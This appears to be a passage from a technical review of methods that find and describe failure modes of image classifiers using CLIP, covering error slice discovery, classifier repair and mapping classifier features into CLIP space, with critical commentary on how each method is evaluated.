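In ImageNet, the direction for red wolves reflected coat colour, and the direction for tench, a freshwater fish, reflected whether a person was holding it. The captions found for a ResNet-18 also separated easy from hard images for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, almost as well as captions found for those models themselves, so many of them probably describe what makes the photographs hard for any classifier trained on ImageNet.

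On the third dataset, ChestX-ray14, the classifier had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among images without effusion, the SVM flagged blurrier and darker ones as likely errors. Jain and colleagues suspected that the patient's position explained this. Most chest X-rays are taken from back to front, which requires a patient well enough to stand. The others are front-to-back (AP) views, which are usually less clear. AP views made up 38.2% of the images without effusion, but 55.4% of the errors and 59.8% of the flagged images. The classifier got 12.6% of the images without effusion wrong, which implies an error rate of about 18% for AP views and 9% for the rest.

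This is the best-supported of the three findings because the AP labels come from the dataset rather than from CLIP. The cause is still unknown. The classifier may react to the blur, to the letters "AP" or "portable" that often appear on the image, or to other signs of illness in patients who cannot stand.

### When CLIP judges its own description

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not label coat colour or grass, so Jain and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by their similarity to a caption in CLIP space and measured the classifier's accuracy on the closest ones. Accuracy was lower on the images closest to the hard captions than on those closest to the easy ones. They call this check a proxy and show some of the closest images to confirm that they match the captions.

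Every stage depends on CLIP. Its image vectors determine the failure direction, its text vectors determine which caption fits that direction, and the similarity between image and text vectors determines which images count as examples of the caption. If CLIP matches a phrase with the wrong images, the mistake affects both the description and the test.

Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of all cats and also 80% of white cats on grass, so "white cats on grass" is a wrong description of its errors. It recognises only 50% of pale, blurry cats, which CLIP also scores highly for this phrase. If the 100 images with the highest scores contain 60 white cats on grass and 40 pale, blurry cats, the accuracy on them is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. This is 12 points lower than the accuracy on all cats, so the check appears to confirm the description.

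A ranking also has no natural cut-off. If only eight of ImageNet's 50 red wolf images fit a caption, the twenty closest to it must include at least twelve that don't.

The check does have some value. It uses the classifier's real errors on images that played no part in fitting the SVM, so it can confirm that errors are more common in the part of CLIP space near the caption. Whether the words describe the images there is a separate question, and answering it requires a judge other than CLIP:

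1. **Fix the phrase and its limits.** Decide, for example, whether a cream-coloured cat counts as white.
2. **Collect fresh images of the class.** With 99 captions to choose from, one may fit the errors in a particular set by chance.
3. **Have people label the property.** They should not see the classifier's predictions, which could influence their decisions in doubtful cases.
4. **Compare the error rates with and without the property.** For "white cats on grass", white cats elsewhere and other cats on grass would show whether the colour, the grass or the combination matters.

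### How often people's descriptions hold up

The user study by Johnson and colleagues, in which computer science students described where an object detector did badly, comes fairly close to this design. Each student saw twelve groups of 20 images. For each description, CLIP ranked images of the relevant object, such as a giraffe. The researchers then went down the ranking and, following a written guide, picked out up to 40 images that matched the description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical images of the object. They required at least 15 matching images, which they found for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

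| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 51% of the descriptions were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The random errors are a useful baseline, since someone who looks through an unsorted handful of mistakes will already be right about a third of the time.

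Participants could not tell from the images whether their descriptions were correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of such groups. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* gives an example of how a description can fit the images and still be wrong. If a classifier recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people, a method that searches for errors may collect the other 10%. Every image in the group then shows a zebra with people, and the accuracy in the group is 0%, although the classifier recognises most such zebras.

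Three people described each group. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Asking several people is therefore an easy way to collect competing hypotheses, which then need testing.

The study's test has some weaknesses. People judged which images matched a description, but they saw the images in order of CLIP score, so matching images with low scores were less likely to be counted. The 100 comparison images were those with the highest CLIP scores for "a photo of" the object. They may be unusually clear pictures, which would exaggerate the accuracy gap. The samples were also small. If accuracy is 50% on 40 matching images and 70% on the 100 others, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points. The averages in the table are therefore more reliable than the result for any single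 description.

### Weaknesses that no group reveals

Testing descriptions one by one cannot show what a method has missed. The blindspot paper measured this with SpotCheck, a program that generates pictures of coloured shapes. The researchers trained 100 classifiers to detect squares and gave each one to three weaknesses. They created each weakness by mislabelling training images that had a certain combination of properties. Because they controlled every property, they knew all of a classifier's weaknesses and could count both misses and false alarms. Among the groups of images a method returned, they took those with at least 80% of their images inside a weakness, and counted the weakness as found if these groups together covered at least 80% of it.

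They then planted weaknesses in classifiers of real photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table includes two older methods, Spotlight and Barlow.

| Method | Weaknesses found, shapes | False alarms, shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Even with the lenient thresholds, the best method missed half of the weaknesses in photographs. In the shapes experiment, methods commonly missed weaknesses by merging several into one group. False alarms are impossible to count on photographs because a classifier may also have natural weaknesses there.

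PlaneSpot, from the same researchers, clusters the classifier's own features, compressed to two dimensions, together with the classifier's confidence. In *Blindspot Discovery*, it did better than Domino on photographs overall, but Domino found more when a classifier had a single, broadly defined weakness. Domino also did better in the user study, so a method that is better at finding the right images is not necessarily better at helping people describe the errors correctly.

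### Hypotheses first, images second

A cluster is defined only by its members, so someone has to describe the cluster before anyone can say whether a new image belongs to it. PRIME, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, avoids this by starting from tags such as "black", "hanging" and "branch", which apply to new images directly. But the tagging model decides which images have the tags, both in the search and in the test. If it confuses branches with ropes, the error rate will be measured on some of the wrong images, so people still need to check a sample of the tags.

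Tags are also poor at expressing relations. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" leave open which of the two is hiding the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, replace them with full sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Their method studies object detectors, which mark each object in an image with a box, and needs no fixed list of captions:

1. A language model reads a short description of the task and lists conditions under which a detector might fail.
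2. A vision-language model describes regions in a sample of the images. The language model looks for recurring properties in these descriptions and turns them into further hypotheses.
3. For each hypothesis and each object, the vision-language model answers whether the object fits. Its relative preference for "yes" over "no" gives a score between 0 and 1.
4. The program keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It considers only scores above 0.5, because lower ones include many irrelevant objects.

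The fourth step can reject a plausible hypothesis, as it did with "very distant cars", where the errors showed no consistent trend. The test fits a line to the errors in many small windows and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This rule is fairly lenient, since one window could exceed the threshold by chance, but a stricter version based on rank correlation performed about the same.

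To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 photographs. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 error slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these and to a similar set for image segmentation. On average, 7.3 of the ten objects that GH-ESD scored highest for a slice belonged to it, compared with 6.3 for the best competing method, the tag-based HiBug2. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, which were far easier to read through than HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model classified 74% of the hypotheses as matching one of the experts' slices, compared with 36% of the combinations.

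These results are probably better than a user should expect. The researchers replaced all errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so the methods had no unrelated mistakes to sort through. They also used the same language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to write the hypotheses and to judge them.

The score was already 6.2 out of ten with only the hypotheses from the first step, which the language model wrote without seeing any images, but 2.1 with only those drawn from the images. The method is therefore good at confirming difficulties that a well-informed person would expect, such as objects that hide each other. There is less evidence that it would discover a surprising flaw in a particular dataset.

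Zhang and colleagues also compared models for the third step, on a benchmark of image classifiers with planted shortcuts. SigLIP, which compares vectors as CLIP does, scored 5.1 out of ten, while the generative model they chose, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 6.9. SigLIP took 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, not counting the time to compute the vectors, and Qwen took 10 seconds. Comparing vectors is therefore a fast way to find candidates, but using a model that answers a question about each image is a more accurate way to check whether they fit.

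### Free text, reports and the danger of testing only on errors

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also uses clusters, but without a caption list. The tool groups a detector's errors by the appearance of the object and its surroundings. One model answers questions about each error, a language model generates up to ten follow-up questions, and the tool condenses the answers into a paragraph about the whole group. Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance tried the tool and generally liked it, but two found the explanations superficial.

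Some explanations were wrong. According to the summary for one group of dog images, the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, the towels and pillows hid part of the dog. Most of the explanations for single images had included the detail that only part of the dog was detected, but the language model introduced the error when it combined them.

The tool also lets users test their own ideas, but the results can mislead. An engineer suspected that snow was a problem for a car detector and typed "Car in the snow weather". The tool returned five false alarms and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 (the share of reported cars that were real) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars that the detector found), compared with about 0.8 for both over all images. However, the search covers only the detector's errors. The tool adds correct detections that lie close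 to those errors in its feature space, whether or not they show snow, and the precision and recall imply that it added only three. Such a search will make almost any phrase look like a weakness, so the engineer would need to count all cars in snow, including those the detector found.

In medicine, the words for describing errors can come from existing reports on the images. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to chest X-rays accompanied by written reports and technical records. It uses BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medicine, to turn the images, reports and records into vectors. After clustering, the program looks for words that are more prominent in the reports and records of a group of errors than in those of correctly classified images of the same class.

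They tested this on classifiers with planted flaws, repeating each experiment 100 times. For the best group, the table gives the share of its ten most typical images that belonged to the planted slice. The last row gives the share of all errors that belonged to the slice, without clustering.

| Information used | Shortcut | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
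| Image and records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Records only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The records worked so well for the rare view because they include the view. For wrong labels, clustering the images was no better than taking all errors together. The words were informative in all three cases. "Tube" and "line" pointed to the medical devices behind the shortcut, and "lateral" named the rare view. "Portable" was a less obvious clue to front-to-back X-rays, which were part of the slice with wrong labels.

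To assess a word, Liu and colleagues measure whether its BioMedCLIP similarity is higher to the errors than to the correctly classified images. They also used BioMedCLIP to form the groups, so this repeats the circular check. A better test would use the same data to compare the classifier's error rates on images with and without "portable" in their records.

### Repair with selected images

A developer can use a failure direction to repair a classifier without describing the direction in words, by emphasising the images with the lowest decision values during training. Jain and colleagues tried this on the CelebA age classifier with the planted gender shortcut. They retrained it with double weight on all training images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors, and compared this with doubling the weight of all images labelled as old women or young men in the dataset.

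| Accuracy | Young men | Old women | Young women | Old men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 54.2% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| Flagged images doubled | 59.0% | 56.8% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| True minority doubled | 60.0% | 56.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 79.7% |

The SVMs did nearly as well as the true labels, but both gains were small. The classifier still got more than 40% of the young men and old women wrong, so knowing exactly which group is affected doesn't guarantee an effective repair.

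Another option is to add new training images. For the CIFAR-100 classifier with one rare subclass in each superclass, Jain and colleagues added 100 images per superclass from a reserve. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.2% with random images, 71.6% with the images on which the classifier was least confident, and 72.0% with those the SVMs ranked hardest. Most of the overall gain came from having more data. The SVMs' advantage was in the rare subclasses, where their selection helped more than either alternative.

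Yan and colleagues retrained a person detector after experts had picked out eight groups of its errors. They retrieved training images similar to these groups, either by appearance or by CLIP's score for the written description, and trained the detector on them for one more pass. Its mean average precision (mAP), a measure of how well it finds objects, rose from 75.4% to 78.8% when they selected images by appearance and to 78.5% when they used the descriptions. An extra pass over the original training data lowered mAP to 72.7%, so additional training alone doesn't explain the gain. However, they apparently measured the improvement on the same validation images that had revealed the errors, so the gain might be smaller on new images.

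### Repair with generated images

If no extra photographs are available, an image generator can make pictures from the caption, but the caption then has to be right. For the weak CIFAR-10 classifier, Jain and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures per class from the hard caption, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". They added these to the training data and retrained only the classifier's last layer. For comparison, they did the same with pictures from a generic caption ("a photo of a cat") and from the easy caption.

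Pictures made from the hard captions raised accuracy on the real test images closest to those captions more than generic pictures did. In the control, pictures made from the easy captions helped no more than generic pictures on the test images closest to the easy captions. The benefit therefore doesn't arise whenever the generated pictures and the test images share a caption. But the control is not conclusive, because the classifier already did well on the easy images and had less room to improve. A stronger control would use other specific captions on which the classifier does badly for unrelated reasons.

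CLIP again determined which test images belonged to the hard group. It also influenced the generated pictures, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to process its prompts. Testing the classifier on photographs labelled by people would show whether it had really improved on white cats on grass.

The repair also lowered overall accuracy, from 79.1% to 78.4% with generic pictures, 78.5% with easy ones and 77.8% with hard ones. With the hard pictures, the classifier made about 130 more errors in total on the 10,000 test images, even though it improved on the hard group. Whether that is acceptable depends on which mistakes matter most in use.

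The largest reported gain comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with real photographs. They fine-tuned a detector with extra weight on training images in which a person partly hides a bicycle. Its mAP for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on all bicycle images. But the repair also used a learning rate five times as high and a training method that shifts weight towards whichever kinds of object the detector handles worst. The scores cover all bicycles, not only partly hidden ones. Repeating the repair with the same settings but with randomly chosen images as the error slice would show how much of the gain came from the description.

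## Mapping the classifier's features into CLIP space directly

Most of the methods described so far connect a classifier to CLIP space through a particular set of images, such as a neuron's exemplars or the classifier's errors. Moayeri and colleagues instead fit an aligner, a linear map that turns the target model's features into vectors in CLIP space. A user can then compare a phrase with anything mapped this way, such as the features of one photograph, the weights of a class or a single neuron.

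### Fitting the aligner

The aligner works on the features that the target model computes just before its final layer. For ResNet-50, these are 2,048 numbers per image. With *z<sub>i</sub>* for the features of image *i* and *I<sub>i</sub>* for CLIP's vector of the same image, the aligner is *h*(*z*) = *W*<sup>⊤</sup>*z* + *b*, and the fit chooses the matrix *W* and the vector *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| W^{\top} z_i + b - I_i \big\|^2$$

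This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each coordinate of CLIP space. With 512 coordinates, *W* has about a million entries. Neither model changes during the fit. Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet's training photographs without their labels, and about six passes over them were enough. They allowed only a linear map with an offset because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features.

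They judged the fit on held-out images in two ways. The first is R², the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the aligner predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the aligner}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average vector}}$$

Maps fitted between many pairs of models often had an R² above 0.6. An R² of 0.6 still leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and the loss may be larger for some concepts than for others. A user can check a particular phrase by comparing its similarity to the mapped features with its similarity to CLIP's own vectors for the same images.

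The second measure, retained accuracy, is the accuracy that the other model's classification layer achieves on the mapped features, divided by that model's normal accuracy. For CLIP, the classification layer consists of the vectors of the class names. If CLIP classifies 70% of the images correctly with its own features and 63% with the mapped features, the retained accuracy is 0.9. Many models kept most of CLIP's accuracy when mapped into its space. Maps from CLIP to other models did worse, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to CLIP's vectors having fewer coordinates.

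A map that classifies well can still lose information that other tasks need. Moayeri and colleagues also trained an aligner directly to classify ImageNet photographs by their class names. It was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the regression aligner on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11 points less accurate on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures or hair colour. The regression aligner preserves more of this information because it is trained to predict CLIP's whole vector.

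### Comparing phrases with photographs

Moayeri and colleagues tested the mapped features with zero-shot classification. They put each class name into several templates, such as "a photo of the large …", and averaged the resulting text vectors. They then assigned each image to the class whose average was closest to the image's mapped features. The models had about 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet, which has roughly 0.3% as many images as CLIP's training data.

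Vision transformers trained without labels sorted animals into 17 broad groups with 85% accuracy, compared with 6% for guessing. A few models beat the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors, most of them at recognising colours. But the colour test had only eleven images, one plain patch for each colour, so a single image changed the accuracy by nine percentage points.

On handwritten digits and house numbers, most models did little better than guessing. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes the digits, since classifying ImageNet hardly requires it. But the aligner was also trained on ImageNet, so it may have lost information that the features contain. A low score for a phrase is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks the concept. Training a linear classifier on the original features with labelled digits would distinguish between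 the two explanations.

They tested finer properties on RIVAL10, a dataset of ten classes in which people have labelled 28 attributes, such as colours and body parts. The similarity between an attribute's name and the mapped features of a ResNet-50 predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.8. For 72% of the attributes, the AUC was at least 0.75. The predictions were best for body parts and worst for colours, which is another reason to doubt the colour test above.

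A new linear classifier given only the 28 similarity scores recognised 93.8% of the images, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels. The gap is surprisingly small, given that the scores predicted the attributes only moderately well, so the scores probably also contain information about the class beyond the attributes they are named after. The design makes mistakes easier to trace. In one example, the classifier mistook a truck under a blue sky for a ship, and the score for "blue" contributed much more to "ship" than to "truck".

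The same scores can describe a whole dataset. ImageNet classifiers do badly on ObjectNet, a test set of photographs taken in people's homes. Its images scored significantly higher for "indoors" than ImageNet's did. To search for images that meet several conditions, Moayeri and colleagues scored each phrase separately and set a threshold for each, for example requiring a high score for "skis" and a low one for "snow". Combining the conditions in one phrase worked less well because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations and gives some words too much weight.

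### Turning class vectors into words

The aligner can also translate vectors that don't come from an image. A classifier's final layer holds one weight vector per class, in the same space as the image features, and an image's score for a class is essentially the dot product of its features and that class's vector. Moayeri and colleagues first had to rescale the class vectors to the typical size of image features, because otherwise the offset *b* could have too much or too little influence. They then mapped the vectors into CLIP space and gave them to ZeroCap, a method that steers the language model GPT-2 towards text that fits a CLIP vector, which completed the phrase "Image of a" with a single word.

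For each word, two crowd workers looked at a collage of images from the class and judged whether the word described the main object, a similar object, or another object common in the images, or was unrelated.

| Target model | Any of the first three answers | Main or similar object | Main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 94.5% | 84.6% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.1% | 88.4% | 71.4% |
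| Vision transformer trained with DINO | 92.2% | 76.5% | 60.5% |

Moayeri and colleagues summarise this as success in over 92% of cases, but that figure counts every word with some relevance to the class. On average, workers said that the word described the main object in only 67% of their answers. Among the words given for ResNet-50, "lizard" for an alligator and "python" for a boa constrictor are near misses, while "glucose" for a ballpoint pen is plainly wrong. The study doesn't report ratings for random words, which would show how lenient the workers were.

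About 11% of the answers name another common object, and these may be the most useful for finding faults. For the class "water tower", one model's vector produced "freeway", which suggests that the vector also reflects the usual surroundings. Like CLIP-Dissect's test on output neurons, this test is otherwise easy, because training has tied each vector to one class and the aligner has seen photographs of every class.

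### How much the aligner does without images

The aligner needs even more images than CLIP-Dissect usually does, which weakens the contrast that Moayeri and colleagues draw with methods that "engage probe datasets or exemplars". However, a fifth of ImageNet's training set, about a quarter of a million photographs, gave nearly the same result as all of it, and photographs from a third of the classes were also enough.

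Training the aligner only once also saves little work when a user adds a phrase, because CLIP-Dissect only has to recompute its scores from stored vectors and activations, and SemanticLens needs no more work than the aligner. The aligner's larger advantage is that it can map any direction in the feature space, and any new photograph, into CLIP space. Finding a failure direction still requires labelled images to identify which predictions are wrong.

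The map also depends on the training images. If snow and skis always appeared together in them, the regression could not separate the features for snow from the features for skis. Studying a medical classifier would require refitting the aligner on medical images, probably with a medical CLIP model.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, fit their map without images, and it goes in the opposite direction. They train a small network on the 1,000 ImageNet classes to turn the text vector of a class name into the classifier's weight vector for that class. Training takes about ten seconds, and the text encoder is not CLIP's. The network can then place any phrase in the classifier's own feature space. However, 1,000 class names provide little information about where to place phrases that are unlike them, and Sammani and Deligiannis call the problem ill-posed.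 Their method does use CLIP in its last step, where it writes several explanations for an image and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score.

### What the aligner says about one neuron

Suppose neuron *k* rises by an amount δ while all the other neurons stay the same. With *w<sub>k</sub>* for row *k* of *W*, the mapped feature changes by

$$h(z + \delta e_k) - h(z) = \delta\, W^{\top} e_k = \delta\, w_k$$

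where *e<sub>k</sub>* has a 1 in position *k* and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's direction in CLIP space is therefore row *k* of the weight matrix. (In papers that write the map as *Wz* + *b*, it is column *k*.) For a phrase with the text vector *t*, the dot product with the mapped feature rises by δ(*w<sub>k</sub>* · *t*).

The best linear prediction of CLIP's score for the phrase, using all the neurons together, is *t* · *h*(*z*), and *w<sub>k</sub>* · *t* is neuron *k*'s weight in it. This holds because linear regression fits each coordinate of CLIP space separately, and the best prediction of a weighted sum of coordinates is the same weighted sum of the separate predictions. Matching methods instead compare the score with one neuron at a time.

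An invented example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how the answers can differ. Two neurons have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On every image, CLIP's score for "snow" equals the activation of neuron 1. Regression finds the weights β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> that solve

$$\beta_1 + 0.8\,\beta_2 = 1, \qquad 0.8\,\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 0.8$$

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
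|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the score for "snow" | 1 | 0.8 |
| Regression weight for "snow" | 1 | 0 |

A matching method may label both neurons "snow", unless a word such as "skis" fits neuron 2 better. Regression gives the label only to neuron 1, because neuron 2 adds no information once neuron 1 is known.

Matching is suited to finding what the images that activate a neuron tend to show. A search for every neuron that responds to snow, perhaps to delete some of them, should therefore include neuron 2. Regression is suited to finding which neuron supplies the information when several respond to the same images. Neither method shows whether the classifier uses the neuron, because the classifier's final layer may give neuron 2 a large weight even though the aligner gives it none.

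A neuron's correlation with a score and its regression weight can have opposite signs. If the score for "snow" were the activation of neuron 1 minus 0.3 times that of neuron 2, neuron 2 would have a correlation of 0.64 with the score but a regression weight of −0.3. Images that activate neuron 2 usually show snow, but increasing its activation alone moves the mapped feature away from "snow".

Regression weights also become unreliable when neurons are strongly correlated. With two neurons, a correlation of 0.8 makes the sampling variance of each weight 2.8 times as large as with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 50 times as large. The published aligner was fitted with a small penalty on large weights, which tends to spread weight across similar neurons. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 would change the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.81 and 0.14. Before trusting a label based on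 one row, a user could refit the aligner on different images and check that the label stays the same.

Linear Explanations, described earlier, uses regression to predict one neuron's activation from many concept scores, which separates the effects of related concepts. The aligner instead predicts a concept score from many neurons, so it separates the effects of related neurons.

### What CLIP sees and what the classifier uses

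The main objection to alignment is that the map may describe what CLIP encodes about a photograph rather than what led the classifier to its prediction. The regression keeps any feature that helps predict CLIP's vectors, even if the classifier's final layer doesn't use it.

Suppose a classifier has two features, one for whiskers and one for cushions, with values of 3 and 4 on a photograph of a cat. The classifier's score for "cat" is twice the whiskers feature, so cushions have no effect on it. If the aligner leaves the features unchanged, and "whiskers" and "cushions" have the text vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the photograph's cosine similarities with the two words are 0.6 and 0.8, so it is described as "cushions".

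A better fit would not solve this problem. With an R² of 1, the mapped features would equal CLIP's own vectors, so every classifier with a perfect aligner would get the same description of a given photograph. The description would show that the classifier's features contain the information described, but not that the classifier's prediction depends on that information.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found real examples of this in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. Moayeri and colleagues' Text-To-Concept method returned "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat". When a photograph showed several objects, the method returned the same phrases for each predicted class, because its score depends only on the photograph. In one case, its explanation for the prediction "person" was a sedan shape, a dashboard and a steering wheel.

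Their own method, TEXTER, keeps the aligner but changes what goes through it:

1. Find the six neurons that contribute most to the prediction.
2. Generate an artificial image that activates these neurons strongly, called a concept image.
3. Run the concept image through the classifier and the aligner.
4. Choose the closest phrases from a list of 130, which a language model and a vision-language model have written for this prediction.

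For the cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots". The concept images retain much of what the classifier responds to. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a standard vision transformer, the figure was only 11%, but it rose to 99% when the method used sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. However, the aligner learned from photographs, so it may not translate artificial images equally well.

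For ResNet-50 on 100 photographs, the average CLIP similarity between phrases and concept images was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept and 0.205 for random phrases from the list. This comparison is biased towards TEXTER, which selects phrases for their closeness to the same concept images.

### Measuring a phrase's effect on the prediction

In a later paper, the same researchers stopped ranking phrases by similarity. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, introduced FaithTrace, which ranks phrases by their effect on the classifier's score for the predicted class. For each phrase *t*, it finds the direction in which a small change of the features would most increase their similarity to the phrase after mapping:

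$$v_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial z} \cos\big(h(z),\, t\big)$$

It then computes how fast the score *g<sub>c</sub>* of class *c* rises along this direction:

$$\text{influence of } t = \nabla g_c(z) \cdot \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

In the cat example, the direction for "whiskers" is (0.8, −0.6) and the direction for "cushions" is (−0.8, 0.6). The class score rises by 2 for each unit of the first feature and doesn't depend on the second, so the influences are 1.6 and −1.6, and FaithTrace would choose "whiskers". The influence of "cushions" is negative because a vector can become more similar to "cushions" by turning away from "whiskers", even though cushions themselves have no effect on the class score.

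Yamauchi and colleagues measured the influence of each method's top phrase on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for five classifiers:

| Method | Average influence, ResNet-50 | Phrases with negative influence, ResNet-50 | Phrases with negative influence, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the list | −0.041 | 85.5% | 62.1–85.5% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | 35.4–48.7% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 25.4–62.5% |
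| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.7–4.2% |

FaithTrace was bound to win because it selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures. The comparison between TEXTER and Text-To-Concept is fairer because neither uses this quantity. TEXTER had the higher average on four of the five models, and this is better evidence for TEXTER than its own test on concept images.

The row for random phrases is odd. Most phrases on the list describe typical features of the predicted class, so most of them probably don't count against it. This result may arise partly because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space. Moving an image's vector towards any phrase then also moves it towards text in general, which may lower the class score regardless of the phrase's meaning. This shift affects the share of phrases with negative influence more than it affects their ranking, so the percentages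 are hard to interpret on their own.

Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features by larger steps, up to 32% of their length, and measured how much more confident the classifier was in the predicted class than in the next most likely one. In this test, moving towards Text-To-Concept's phrases gave slightly worse results than moving towards random phrases on four of the five models.

FaithTrace can make an error easier to understand. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Text-To-Concept described the photograph as "bird in motion", while FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most of the training images of little blue herons show wetlands, so the classifier may have relied on the background. But FaithTrace depends on the aligner for the direction that represents "wetland habitat", and if that direction is wrong, it will measure the influence of something else. Editing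 the wetland out of the photograph and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

### Erasing a concept and mapping back

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fit a second linear map, from CLIP space back to the classifier's features. They map an image's features into CLIP space, erase one or more concepts, map the result back and let the classifier's final layer make a new prediction. One of their erasure methods looks for the smallest change that brings the erased concepts' scores to 0 without changing any other concept's score.

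They search for two kinds of explanation. The first is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction when all others on the list are erased. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. The second is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. This can find combinations that testing concepts one at a time would miss. For example, if two concepts each suffice on their own, the prediction changes only when both are erased.

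A single prediction can have thousands of explanations. One search over a list of 200 concepts found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image for a satellite-image classifier that had mistaken lakes for pasture. Any one set therefore explains little about why the classifier made its prediction. Canizales and colleagues count how often each set occurs across many images with the same prediction or error, and report the most frequent ones.

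Unlike a similarity score, a changed prediction comes from the classifier itself, but it may also come from errors in the maps. The map from CLIP back to the classifier is likely to be the weaker one, since Moayeri and colleagues found that maps from CLIP to other models retained less accuracy. The erasure step can also add errors. With VGG19, an older convolutional network, one erasure method often changed the prediction before it had removed any concept, and Canizales and colleagues dropped it for that network. Sending features through both maps without erasing anything is therefore a necessary control, and erasing a random direction by the same amount would be another.

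### MICLIP and the direct comparison with CLIP-Dissect

Text-To-Concept translates images and class vectors but was not tested on hidden neurons. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear map to give each neuron, or each feature of a sparse autoencoder, a vector in CLIP space. For a neuron, this vector is the row *w<sub>k</sub>* derived above, and the label is the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to it. The map is fitted to 100,000 ImageNet photographs with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. This loss trains the map to place an image's activations closer to CLIP's vector for that image than to its vectors for other images, and closer to the text vector of the class the model predicted than to those of other classes.

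Shi and colleagues argue that a linear map trained only on full sets of activations also works for a single neuron, because the map of the whole is the sum of the maps of its parts. The map does decompose this way, but training constrains only the sum, so it may not fit each part. If two neurons always had the same activation, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 would give identical results on every image but very different descriptions of the two neurons.

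They also compared MICLIP with CLIP-Dissect. On the output neurons of ResNet-50, MICLIP found the right name among the 1,000 class names for 100% of the neurons, and CLIP-Dissect for 95.6%. With the 20,000 common words, closeness in meaning was 0.581 for MICLIP and 0.526 for CLIP-Dissect. But MICLIP learned to match the model's outputs with the names of the predicted classes, which is almost the same task as the test. Simply ranking the classes by each neuron's average activation found the right name in 99.4% of cases.

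A second comparison used hidden layers. For each ImageNet class, each method picked the five neurons or features that best fitted the class name, and the researchers set these to zero. A larger drop in accuracy on that class means the method found units that matter more for recognizing it. The table includes the version of MICLIP most like the aligner, which was trained only on the images, without the predicted class names.

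| Units set to zero | CLIP-Dissect | MICLIP, images only | MICLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, neurons | −12.31 | −12.63 | −17.24 |
| ResNet-50, autoencoder features | −7.30 | −8.11 | −10.99 |
| Vision transformer, neurons | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| Vision transformer, autoencoder features | −27.78 | −24.29 | −32.04 |

(Changes in accuracy, in percentage points.)

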